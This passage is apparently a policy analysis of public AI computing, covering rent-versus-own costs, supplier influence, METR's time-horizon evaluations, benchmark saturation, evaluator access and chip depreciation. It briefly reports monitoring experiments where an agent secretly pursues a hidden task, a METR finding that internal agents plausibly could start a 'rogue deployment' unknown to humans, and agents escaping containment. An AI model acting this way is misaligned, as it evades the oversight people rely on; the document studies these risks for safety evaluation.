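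Long-term funding was also unsettled. When NSF advertised the center in 2025, FedScoop reported that Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR, despite support from both parties. NSF will review the center after 24 months, and a second five-year award depends on its performance, the programme's priorities and the money available.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the center was still working out how a permanent NAIRR would operate. It adds that ACCESS, NSF's main programme for allocating time on academic supercomputers, is also in doubt because the award that funds it ends in 2027. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities that do the most research were about 71% of users on these national supercomputers and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. If the permanent NAIRR allocates rented capacity in the same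 way, the same universities will probably get most of it.

### The UK's cloud call and Nvidia's pledge

The UK started with its own machines, and its AI Research Resource gives researchers time on Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In July 2026 the government added a call for cloud access to its guidance page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), which suggests the scheme is moving towards a mix of owned and commercial capacity.

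Nvidia made a much larger offer in October, when it pledged $250 million of computing time, spread evenly over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's British cloud partners will supply the time on machines in the UK. Most of it will go to the wider community of safety researchers, and Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London will each get a share.

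None of this was under contract. Nvidia had not chosen the cloud companies, and the technical design and commercial terms were still open. The terms will determine how much computing the pledge buys. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would buy 20 million hours, enough to keep about 2,300 AI chips running all the time. That is less than half the number in Isambard-AI. At $5 an hour, the pledge would still total $250 million but buy half as much computing.

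### When owning becomes cheaper

An owner pays for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, while someone who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. The cost comparison therefore depends on utilisation, the share of available hours in which a machine does useful work.

Suppose an AI chip costs *P*, including its share of the rest of the system, and the owner replaces it after *L* years. Its yearly depreciation is then *P/L*. Electricity, cooling, repairs and staff add a running cost of *C* a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so renting a similar chip at *r* an hour for a fraction *u* of the year costs 8,760 × *r* × *u*. Renting and owning cost the same when

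u = (P/L + C) / (8,760 × r)

If utilisation is higher than this, owning is cheaper.

Suppose a chip costs £40,000 to buy and £4,000 a year to run, and rents for £2 an hour. Renting it all year would cost £17,520.

| Chip's useful life | Yearly cost of owning | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £12,000 | 68% |
| 4 years | £14,000 | 80% |
| 3 years | £17,333 | 99% |

Isambard-AI was running at more than 90% of capacity when Olson visited. At 90% utilisation and these invented prices, owning costs less than renting only if the chip stays useful for at least 3.4 years. If it stays useful for only three years, the owner would need 99% utilisation, which is practically impossible because engineers have to stop any large machine for maintenance.

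The example also assumes that the rental price never changes. If it starts at £2 and falls by 20% a year, the average over five years is about £1.34, and the break-even point for a five-year life rises from 68% to 102%, so owning can never be cheaper. If the price rises by 10% a year, the break-even point falls to 56%. Planners therefore have to guess both the chip's useful life and its future rental price, and the two guesses are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If better chips arrive sooner than planners expected, the old one has a shorter life and also rents for less, both of which make owning look worse.

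### If rental prices go up

Prices can also rise. Server makers raised theirs sharply in 2026, and cloud companies buy from the same manufacturers, so a public body that rents everything can suddenly get much less for its budget. An owner who bought before the increase avoids the higher prices until the machines need replacing.

A long contract at a fixed price would protect the public body, but it would remove most of the reasons for renting. The body would have to pay for the chips whether or not it used them, and would be stuck with them as they aged. In the invented example, a year's fixed rental at the full price costs £17,520, against £12,000 to own the chip with a five-year life. Suppliers usually give discounts for long contracts, which would narrow the gap, but the supplier would carry little of the risk of obsolescence.

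A better answer is to own enough for the demand that never goes away and rent the rest. Suppose researchers need 400 chips all year round and 1,000 for three months, perhaps before a big conference deadline. With the same invented prices, the yearly costs in millions of pounds are:

| | 5-year life, £2 an hour | 3-year life, £2 an hour | 5-year life, £4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 1,000 chips | 12.0 | 17.3 | 12.0 |
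| Rent everything | 9.6 | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| Own 400, rent 600 for three months | 7.4 | 9.6 | 10.1 |

The mixture is the cheapest or ties for the cheapest in every case. It also limits the loss from a bad guess. If the rental price doubles, renting everything costs twice as much, but the mixture costs only about a third more. The mixture costs the same as renting if the chips last three years, and would cost more if they lasted less. It also needs the building and engineers that renting was supposed to make unnecessary, although for far fewer chips.

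The formula doesn't account for the need to fund rent from a public budget every year. In the 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. If a ministry cuts its spending for a year, the owner of a chip can keep it running for £4,000, while a tenant who needs one 68% of the time has to find about £12,000. A centre that has always rented also has no site or grid connection if it later decides to buy.

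### Sensitive work on commercial machines

Some research uses data or models that their owners won't allow on an outside company's computers. Medical records are the most common case, and American law restricts who may handle them and how. OpenMined received so many healthcare proposals through NAIRR that it now considers privacy protection necessary for useful medical AI research.

Commercial suppliers can meet many of these rules. Microsoft's contribution to NAIRR included computing that complies with the American health privacy law, and Palantir, a data analysis company, offered access to its software on a medical data platform already running at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NSF put the NIH and the Department of Energy in charge of NAIRR Secure, and both have long experience with restricted data. So the objection is too strong if it means private data can never go on a rented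 machine.

Some safety research is harder to do on rented computers. A company may let a public body test an unreleased model only on a computer that the body controls, since anyone who copied the model's parameters would have the whole model. Testing whether an AI agent can break into computer networks requires letting it try, which a cloud company's terms of use may forbid. Some tests also include information that would help an attacker, so the people who write them want as few outsiders as possible to have access to the machine.

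These cases probably justify the public body owning a small secure machine. It would often stand idle, so renting would be cheaper by the break-even formula, but the body would be paying for control. Ordinary work on open-weight models involves no such secrets and can go to whichever supplier is cheapest.

### Suppliers with an interest in the findings

A cloud company or AI developer may care what researchers find on the computers it provides. This is most obvious when researchers are looking for faults in a company's own model. The company could end their access, so researchers who will need it again next year have a reason to soften their criticism.

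Suppliers can also affect which questions people study, without interfering with any results. In the NAIRR pilot, Anthropic offered its model for climate research, while OpenAI set aside credits for work on AI's safety and effects on society. Neither choice is sinister, but a researcher who wanted to study the safety of Anthropic's model could not have used that offer. Nvidia's British pledge covers secure agents, the security of open-weight models and ways to counter threats, and the work will use Nvidia's own software for running agents. A safety researcher with a different idea may find it harder to get computing time.

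Nvidia's interest is partly a simpler commercial one. Its donation will pay for time on its own chips, sold by its partners, and researchers who learn to use its software are more likely to buy its chips later. Dempsey notes that most AI software development already relies on Nvidia's CUDA. Owning the machine doesn't remove this dependence, because Isambard-AI and many other public AI computers also use Nvidia's chips. But if Nvidia dislikes a paper, it can't easily take back chips that a university has bought.

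The usual reply is that a public body should stand between the supplier and the researcher. If the body decides who gets time, a company can't reward friendly groups, and if there are several suppliers, no single one can stop a project by leaving. NAIRR does better at having several suppliers than at keeping them out of allocation. It has more than 25 private partners, but NSF describes their technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". Their involvement makes sense for fixing technical problems, but less sense for deciding whether to support projects that might embarrass their company.

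Cash would solve more of the problem than computing time does, because researchers could spend it with any supplier. Companies are less likely to offer cash, since giving away spare hours costs them less than the list price. A public body that accepts hours can still insist on a written right to publish, minimum notice before a company withdraws, and the freedom to use other companies' software. Nvidia's terms were not yet final in October 2026, so the UK had time to ask for all three.

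## Fifth view: put the money into tests, staff and access to models

Supporters of the fifth view think evaluators lack access to frontier models, people who know how to test them, and tests that are still hard enough to be informative. Even on the best terms, Nvidia's free hours would not let a British researcher test a model that its developer had not yet released. If the supporters are right, a government that builds a computing centre for evaluators is buying them something they mostly don't need.

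The argument depends on where the computing happens. If a company offers a model only over the internet, the model runs on the company's chips, and an evaluator needs only ordinary servers to send it tasks, run the tools it calls and record the results. Companies often waive the bill too. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it access and tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. An evaluator needs its own or rented AI chips mainly to test open-weight models.

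This arrangement also removes a kind of obsolescence that planners have to manage under the other four views. Evaluators test each new frontier model on the newest hardware, which the developer pays for.

One recent METR project cost very little compared with a computing centre. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. That is roughly half a year of one person's work. It would cost about as much as two of the 200,000 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a CERN for AI, at that plan's rate of €500,000 per employee per year. This estimate leaves out the years of work on methods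 that made the visit worthwhile.

### The parts of an evaluation facility

An evaluation facility has five main parts, and they go out of date for different reasons.

| Part | What makes it obsolete | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Models pass nearly everything, or have seen the answers in training | Months of expert writing and checking |
| Software that runs the tests | Models start doing a new kind of work | Rewriting, unless the designers left room for it |
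| Human comparison groups | The tasks change, or people now do such work with AI | Paying people again for every new task |
| Secure computers | Open-weight models outgrow their memory | An ordinary purchase |
| Access agreements | A new model comes out, or a company changes its terms | Negotiation with each company |

The human comparison group does the same tasks as the models, which helps people outside the field interpret a model's score. The secure computers store sensitive test material and let AI agents run where they can do no harm. They need stronger protection as models improve, because newer agents may be able to escape an environment that contained last year's.

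Only the secure computers become outdated at roughly the same rate as chips. Test sets and access agreements can go out of date within months, and renewing an access agreement takes more than money.

### How METR times its tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, relies on most of these parts. METR assembled its first test set, published in March 2025, from two existing collections of longer tasks and 66 new short ones. One of the harder tasks, speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a GPU, takes a specialist about eight hours.

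The people who do the tasks set the scale, so their skill affects every result. METR (January 2026) listed the main weaknesses. Its testers were skilled professionals, but top engineers at AI companies would be faster. Most tasks are isolated, with clear instructions and no large body of existing code to learn first. METR also counts only successful human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

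If half the people who try a task give up, averaging only the times of those who finish makes the task look shorter than it is, and a model that completes it gets too little credit. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%. On some tasks no human succeeded, and METR had to use an estimate.

The fitted curve also gives horizons for other levels of reliability. At an 80% chance of success, a − b·log t equals ln 4, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by e^(−1.39/b). If *b* is 0.8, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still be unreliable on hour-long tasks.

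### Why the tasks ran out

The curve can locate the 50% point well only if the set includes tasks both shorter and longer than that point. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, its horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate is a guess. METR's original set had 170 tasks, but only 14 took people eight hours or more. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes by the end of 2025. Its score therefore depended heavily on a few long tasks.

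In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, with 31 of eight hours or more. If a model passes about half of 14 tasks, chance alone gives its success rate a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and with 31 tasks the error is still about 9 points. The set also contains less information than its size suggests, because a model that can do one task can probably do several similar ones. In March METR (2026) described about 230 tasks in about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks each. At the typical eight attempts per task, testing one model takes about 1,800 runs.

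METR's February progress report, METR (2026), described the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated too, only weeks after the set's release. The new tasks also complicated the long-term trend, because METR did not test its oldest models on them and had to join old results for models from before 2023 to new results for later ones. Any facility with saturated tests will face the same choice. If it keeps them it can't distinguish the best models, and if it replaces them it can't easily compare those models with earlier ones.

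### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

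Human comparison groups get very expensive at this length. Suppose METR wanted thirty new tasks of 100 hours each and paid three people £80 an hour to do each one. Their pay alone would cost £720,000. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later and would cost about £7 million.

Timing people on tasks will eventually take too long as well as cost too much. The models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a full-time worker puts in about 620 hours in that time. Once tasks take that long, the horizon will double before anyone has finished one. At this rate, it would grow from 27 hours to 620 in about 16 months, or by early 2028. The trend may well slow before then, but a facility with a two-year planning process should not assume that it can keep timing people. METR already relies on estimated times for its longest tasks, which is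 probably the start of a move away from timing.

Some tasks of any length are hard to measure because a computer can't grade them. Besides the evaluation designs that METR's staff rejected, the update had models score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. That looks like progress, but it rests on the judgment of METR's own staff. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

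Staff time restricts this kind of test. If a grader needs half an hour per answer, 1,800 runs would take 900 hours, or nearly six months of one person's work for each model. An evaluator would have to run far fewer attempts and accept noisier results, or have another model grade the answers. It would then have to check that model's grading, because this is the kind of judgement where models are weakest.

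METR has tried a method in which nobody has to work longer than eight hours, however good the models become. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours to speed up the same script for retraining a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the result compares only two models on one task, and the method needs a task whose score can keep improving, such as running time. METR calls the study a pilot, and one script can't replace 230 tasks.

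### How quickly benchmarks saturate

METR's difficulty is common. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with agreed scoring, that developers use to compare models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and called one saturated when it could no longer reliably tell the best models apart.

They measured this with an index. For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models and divided the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance would produce. Calling the result *R*, the index is

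S = e^(−R²)

If the top five models have identical scores, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, *S* is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues treated an *S* of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 with an *S* of at least 0.9.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. These are shares at one moment, so they don't show how long a typical benchmark lasts. But if over 40% of benchmarks less than two years old can't separate the top models, a facility that fixes its tests two years before opening should expect many of them to be saturated by the time it opens. The true share may be higher, because most of the sampled benchmarks had appeared in at least five company reports, and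 a benchmark that saturated quickly might never appear in that many.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study counted questions. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √n. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the top five models score between 87% and 92%. If it is counted as 20 questions, the gap is half its standard error and the index is 0.77, which is high. If it is counted as 400, the gap is 2.3 standard errors and the index is 0.005, which is very low. When they reran the study with full question counts, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

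Larger test sets held up better, and expert-written ones held up better than others of similar age. Keeping a benchmark private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the question. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark.

A saturated test is still of some use to a safety evaluator, which needs to know whether any model is good enough at a task such as finding security flaws to be dangerous, rather than which of five models is best at it. If every model fails a test, the evaluator has some reassurance. If every model passes, it has a warning, but it can't tell how far beyond the test the models can go. Old tasks can also be reused. In METR's monitoring experiments, an agent works on an ordinary task from the older set while secretly pursuing another, and a second model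 tries to notice.

### What companies let evaluators see and publish

Better tests are of little use without access to the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model and its written reasoning for ten business days. METR's time-horizon evaluations usually take one to two weeks, so this was enough for one pass, with little time to investigate unexpected results. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Nobody paid METR for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Three weeks later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same terms, with five tasks.

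METR had much more access in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The work involved the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

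After its eleven-week visit to Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. It let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. It also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

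Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of a combined benchmark index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. From the public evidence, an outside reader could reasonably conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled, and can't see most of what led METR to settle on a factor of two.

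It matters whether the speedup was just under or just over two because Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would have known only the more reassuring one.

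According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. This is a serious reason, since the report was about how to speed up AI research, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which decides what is confidential and gains financially from what its rivals don't know. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google chose to publish, which show how much internal evidence can change estimates of what models can do. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives frontier models a time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, while his comparison implies about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the gap may come from employees giving models tasks that nobody could finish, but no evaluator could have discovered the gap from a test set alone.

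Access can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them.

### The two government evaluators

METR is a charity that companies can stop inviting. Governments have so far mostly had the same kind of access, though one might expect them to do better.

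The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government started it in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, renamed it the AI Safety Institute that November, and gave it its present name in February 2025. Its initial budget was less than half of what the UK spent on Isambard-AI. The institute has much of what the fifth view would fund, including its own tests and technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. It also has Inspect, a program for running tests that it released for free in May 2024. Inspect separates the questions, the way a model tackles them and the marking, so staff can replace any of these without rewriting the rest. METR moved its time-horizon work to Inspect in January 2026, which is a good sign that the software can handle long agent tasks as well as questions and answers.

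The institute borrows its large-scale computing. The government promised it priority on Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol also runs for many other users. The companies voluntarily give the institute access to their unreleased models.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the center access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. It also draws on outside expertise through a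 consortium that includes METR.

Neither body has the power to demand access to a model. They can download open-weight models without asking anyone, and in September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chips matter most to a government evaluator when it tests open-weight models, because it has to run them itself. The main exception to this lack of power is the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. METR gives technical help to the Commission's AI Office.

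### Inspectors or a joint laboratory

Some people who want governments to do more about AI safety think they should copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, rather than build a CERN for AI. They argue that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement, which more research would not fix. Companies have already promised to define what levels of risk they would consider intolerable, but no outside body can verify that they keep the promise. A joint laboratory that trailed the leading companies could not make them keep it either. Merging those companies would be much harder than setting up a new agency, so these critics want governments to agree on limits first and then create inspectors to enforce them.

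The planning case for inspectors is stronger than the political one. To stay near the frontier, a laboratory has to keep matching companies' spending, as the 200,000 superchips showed. Inspectors with a legal right of entry don't need to match it, because they can go wherever the newest model is.

The recommended order of events is less convincing. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they signed the treaty that gave its inspectors their best-known job, so an institution can come before the agreement it enforces. More importantly, nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and physicists know how much of it makes a bomb. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. METR's experience suggests that inspectors with full access would still argue about what the evidence meant. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its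 own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. If what is missing is a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe, research is still the bottleneck.

Nuclear history also supports those who reply that inspectors need research capacity of their own. Until 1991 the agency's inspectors in Iraq visited the sites the government had declared. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near those they had been inspecting. The agency then developed environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and laboratories check the wipes for microscopic traces of uranium. In 1997 its member states approved a new type of agreement that gave inspectors wider access. That access would have been less useful without the new methods, which worked only where inspectors could take samples.

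The IAEA inspects reactors without needing comparable ones of its own. It has laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and sends samples to a network of national laboratories. An AI inspectorate could work similarly, with a modest computer for developing methods and priority on a larger one when needed, much as the British institute has. Its researchers could plant a hidden flaw in an open-weight model and check whether their colleagues' tests find it. They could also practise examining a model's internals before asking to do so at a company.

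A body that only inspected would also find it harder to hire than one that did research. People who can design a good evaluation can usually earn much more at an AI company, and few of them would join an inspectorate to run other people's checklists. Even METR, which does research, warns that it may skip some models entirely because its capacity is limited. Within a year or two, an inspection-only body's tests would probably be too easy for the models it was inspecting.

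## How fast AI chips lose their value for research

An inspectorate with a modest computer and a large public centre both have to decide when to replace their chips, though the centre's decision involves many times the cost. The second, third and fourth views give different advice partly because they assume different lifetimes for AI chips, and the evidence on lifetimes looks contradictory at first. At recent rates of improvement, a dollar buys about five times as much AI computing as it did four years earlier. Yet four-year-old chips almost never break, and their rental prices rose in 2026.

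### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the performance an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% range is 36–66% a year, or doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years.

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips sold, across 24 kinds, and divides the total by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip doesn't rate higher just for doing more calculations at lower precision. It then fits a steady growth rate to the twelve quarterly figures.

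Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's 2024 generation took over sales. A centre that waited from early 2023 to mid-2024 to buy an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, would have got 11% more performance for its money. If it had waited one more year and bought the 2024 generation, it would have got at least twice as much. A planner's estimate based on the average rate would have been far too high for the first period and far too low for the second.

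The rate fits the data better over a longer period. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, which is also an improvement of 49% a year.

Real gains may be smaller, because the figures use peak speeds that few programs reach. The prices cover the chip but not the server. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap because Epoch AI uses roughly what those companies pay to have them made, a price no outside buyer could get. Atzori and colleagues' lower figure of 25% a year for GPUs measures gains in the speed of one chip, regardless of price, in 32-bit arithmetic, which matters more to physicists than to AI researchers.

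Better software also lets an old chip do more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year for frontier models. If hardware improves by 50% a year, it explains only a small part of that drop. The rest probably comes from more efficient programs, lower profit margins and smaller models that match older, larger ones. A chip from 2020 can therefore run a much better model today than it could when it was new, even though it falls further behind the newest chips every year.

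### How often chips fail

The most quoted failure rate, about 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, including 148 times because of faulty chips and 72 because of their memory. Those 220 stoppages work out to about nine a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which end with a restart.

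Zeoli instead uses records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where engineers replaced six cards. The replacement rate was 0.36% a year for the A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip, and 0.82% for the H100. The H100 rate is based on two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3%. At 0.82%, Isambard-AI would lose about 45 of its 5,448 chips a year. Oak Ridge ran nearly 28,000 older V100s hard for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a serious memory error.

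Faults matter more to people who use many chips at once. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of error logs from Delta and found that each server was available 99.5% of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. A researcher using one server would hardly notice. But if servers fail independently, all the servers in a 100-server job would be working at the same time only about 60% of the time. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large job would need 5–20% more servers to cover for failures.

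Most of the serious memory faults came from a few chips and appeared while engineers were testing the machine. One chip produced 99% of the most common kind of fault. A centre can therefore remove many of its bad chips before users arrive if it leaves time to stress-test them properly.

Cloud companies keep chips for a long time too. Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, when the model was nine or ten years old, and Microsoft withdrew the V100 at about eight. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason in either case.

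### The argument over company accounts

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year in the accounts if it is expected to last four years and $5,000 a year if it is expected to last eight. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits without changing anything else.

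Large cloud companies have mostly lengthened these lives. Microsoft and Alphabet raised theirs from four years to six, and Meta moved to five and a half in 2025. But that year Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, because AI technology was changing faster.

Michael Burry, the investor in *The Big Short*, thinks companies assume their AI chips will last too long. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software keeps old hardware productive for longer. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) weighs Burry's claim against the rents customers pay for older chips. In *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), the accounting specialist Steve Cooper was not persuaded that the companies' estimates of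 chip life were unreasonable.

Both sides can be partly right. Suppose the price of equivalent computing falls at Epoch AI's rate. After three years, a company that spreads a chip's cost evenly over six years still values it at half the purchase price, but a new chip could do the same work for 30% of that price. After six years, the company values the old chip at nothing, but people may still be queuing to use it. Zeoli similarly argues that chips earn most of their money in their early years, so equal yearly charges overstate current profits even if six years is the right lifetime.

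Rajgopal's warning also applies to public centres. The fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that a centre spent its money well, because it might have done better by buying later. But a university doesn't have to earn its money back by renting out its chips, so the second half of a chip's life is worth more to university researchers than to a shareholder.

### Rents and prices in 2026

In 2025 chips seemed to be losing value fast. TrendForce, a market research company, reported that small cloud providers were pushing rents down, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept theirs largely unchanged. But by early 2026 chips had become so hard to rent that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared finding them to booking tickets on the last flight out. Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data tracks these prices, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that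 rents for the A100, H100 and newer B200 had all risen 15–20% since January.

The sharpest rise came in late summer. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report, gives prices on 7 September from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Change in a month |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | $3.28 | up 22% |
| H200 (H100 with more memory) | $4.56 | not given |
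| B200 (2024 generation) | $6.75 | not given |

The B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 and cost a little over twice as much to rent, so customers paid about the same per calculation on either chip, even though the H100 was four years old. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's latest chips had turned to the H100.

One month's rent is still a poor guide to a chip's value. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, nearly 30% above what customers were paying. By late November, the market had changed direction twice within a year, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI startups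 had rented too much capacity and were quietly trying to sublet it.

Purchase prices rose too, and for a more lasting reason. AI companies were buying so much memory that its price rose about fivefold in six months, according to Atzori and colleagues. That is why the Flatiron Institute's order nearly tripled in price, and server makers were still raising prices in November. The increase was uneven:

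| Equipment | Earlier price | 2026 price |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight AI chips | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Conventional server | $32,000 | $95,000 |
| 200 petabytes of fast storage | $55 million | $96 million |

AI servers rose least in proportion, probably because memory is a smaller part of their cost.

At prices like these, most of the advice to wait no longer holds. If new chips would otherwise give 49% more performance for the same money, but the price of a server rises by 40%, a buyer who waits a year gets only about 6% more performance for the same money. At that rate, a researcher should delay buying only for a calculation that would take about 16 years or longer. For conventional servers, waiting would have more than halved what a budget could buy.

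In *Computing Technology and Market Evolution*, Panzer-Steindel (2024) proposed that CERN make no major purchases for several years, keep its servers for at least seven, and save about 50 million francs for the upgraded collider's computers. If prices are still double when CERN starts buying in 2028, the money will buy half as much. Panzer-Steindel warned that his estimates were uncertain by at least a factor of two. His advice to keep servers longer has held up better, because it lets CERN avoid replacing them at 2026 prices.

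### A lower rank with the same speed

The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in high-precision arithmetic. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Both fell because other countries and companies had installed faster computers.

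A computer's rank falls much faster than its usefulness. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), a computer stays on the list for 1.4 years on average but typically runs for five to seven. An owner who retired a machine when it dropped off the list would lose most of its working life.

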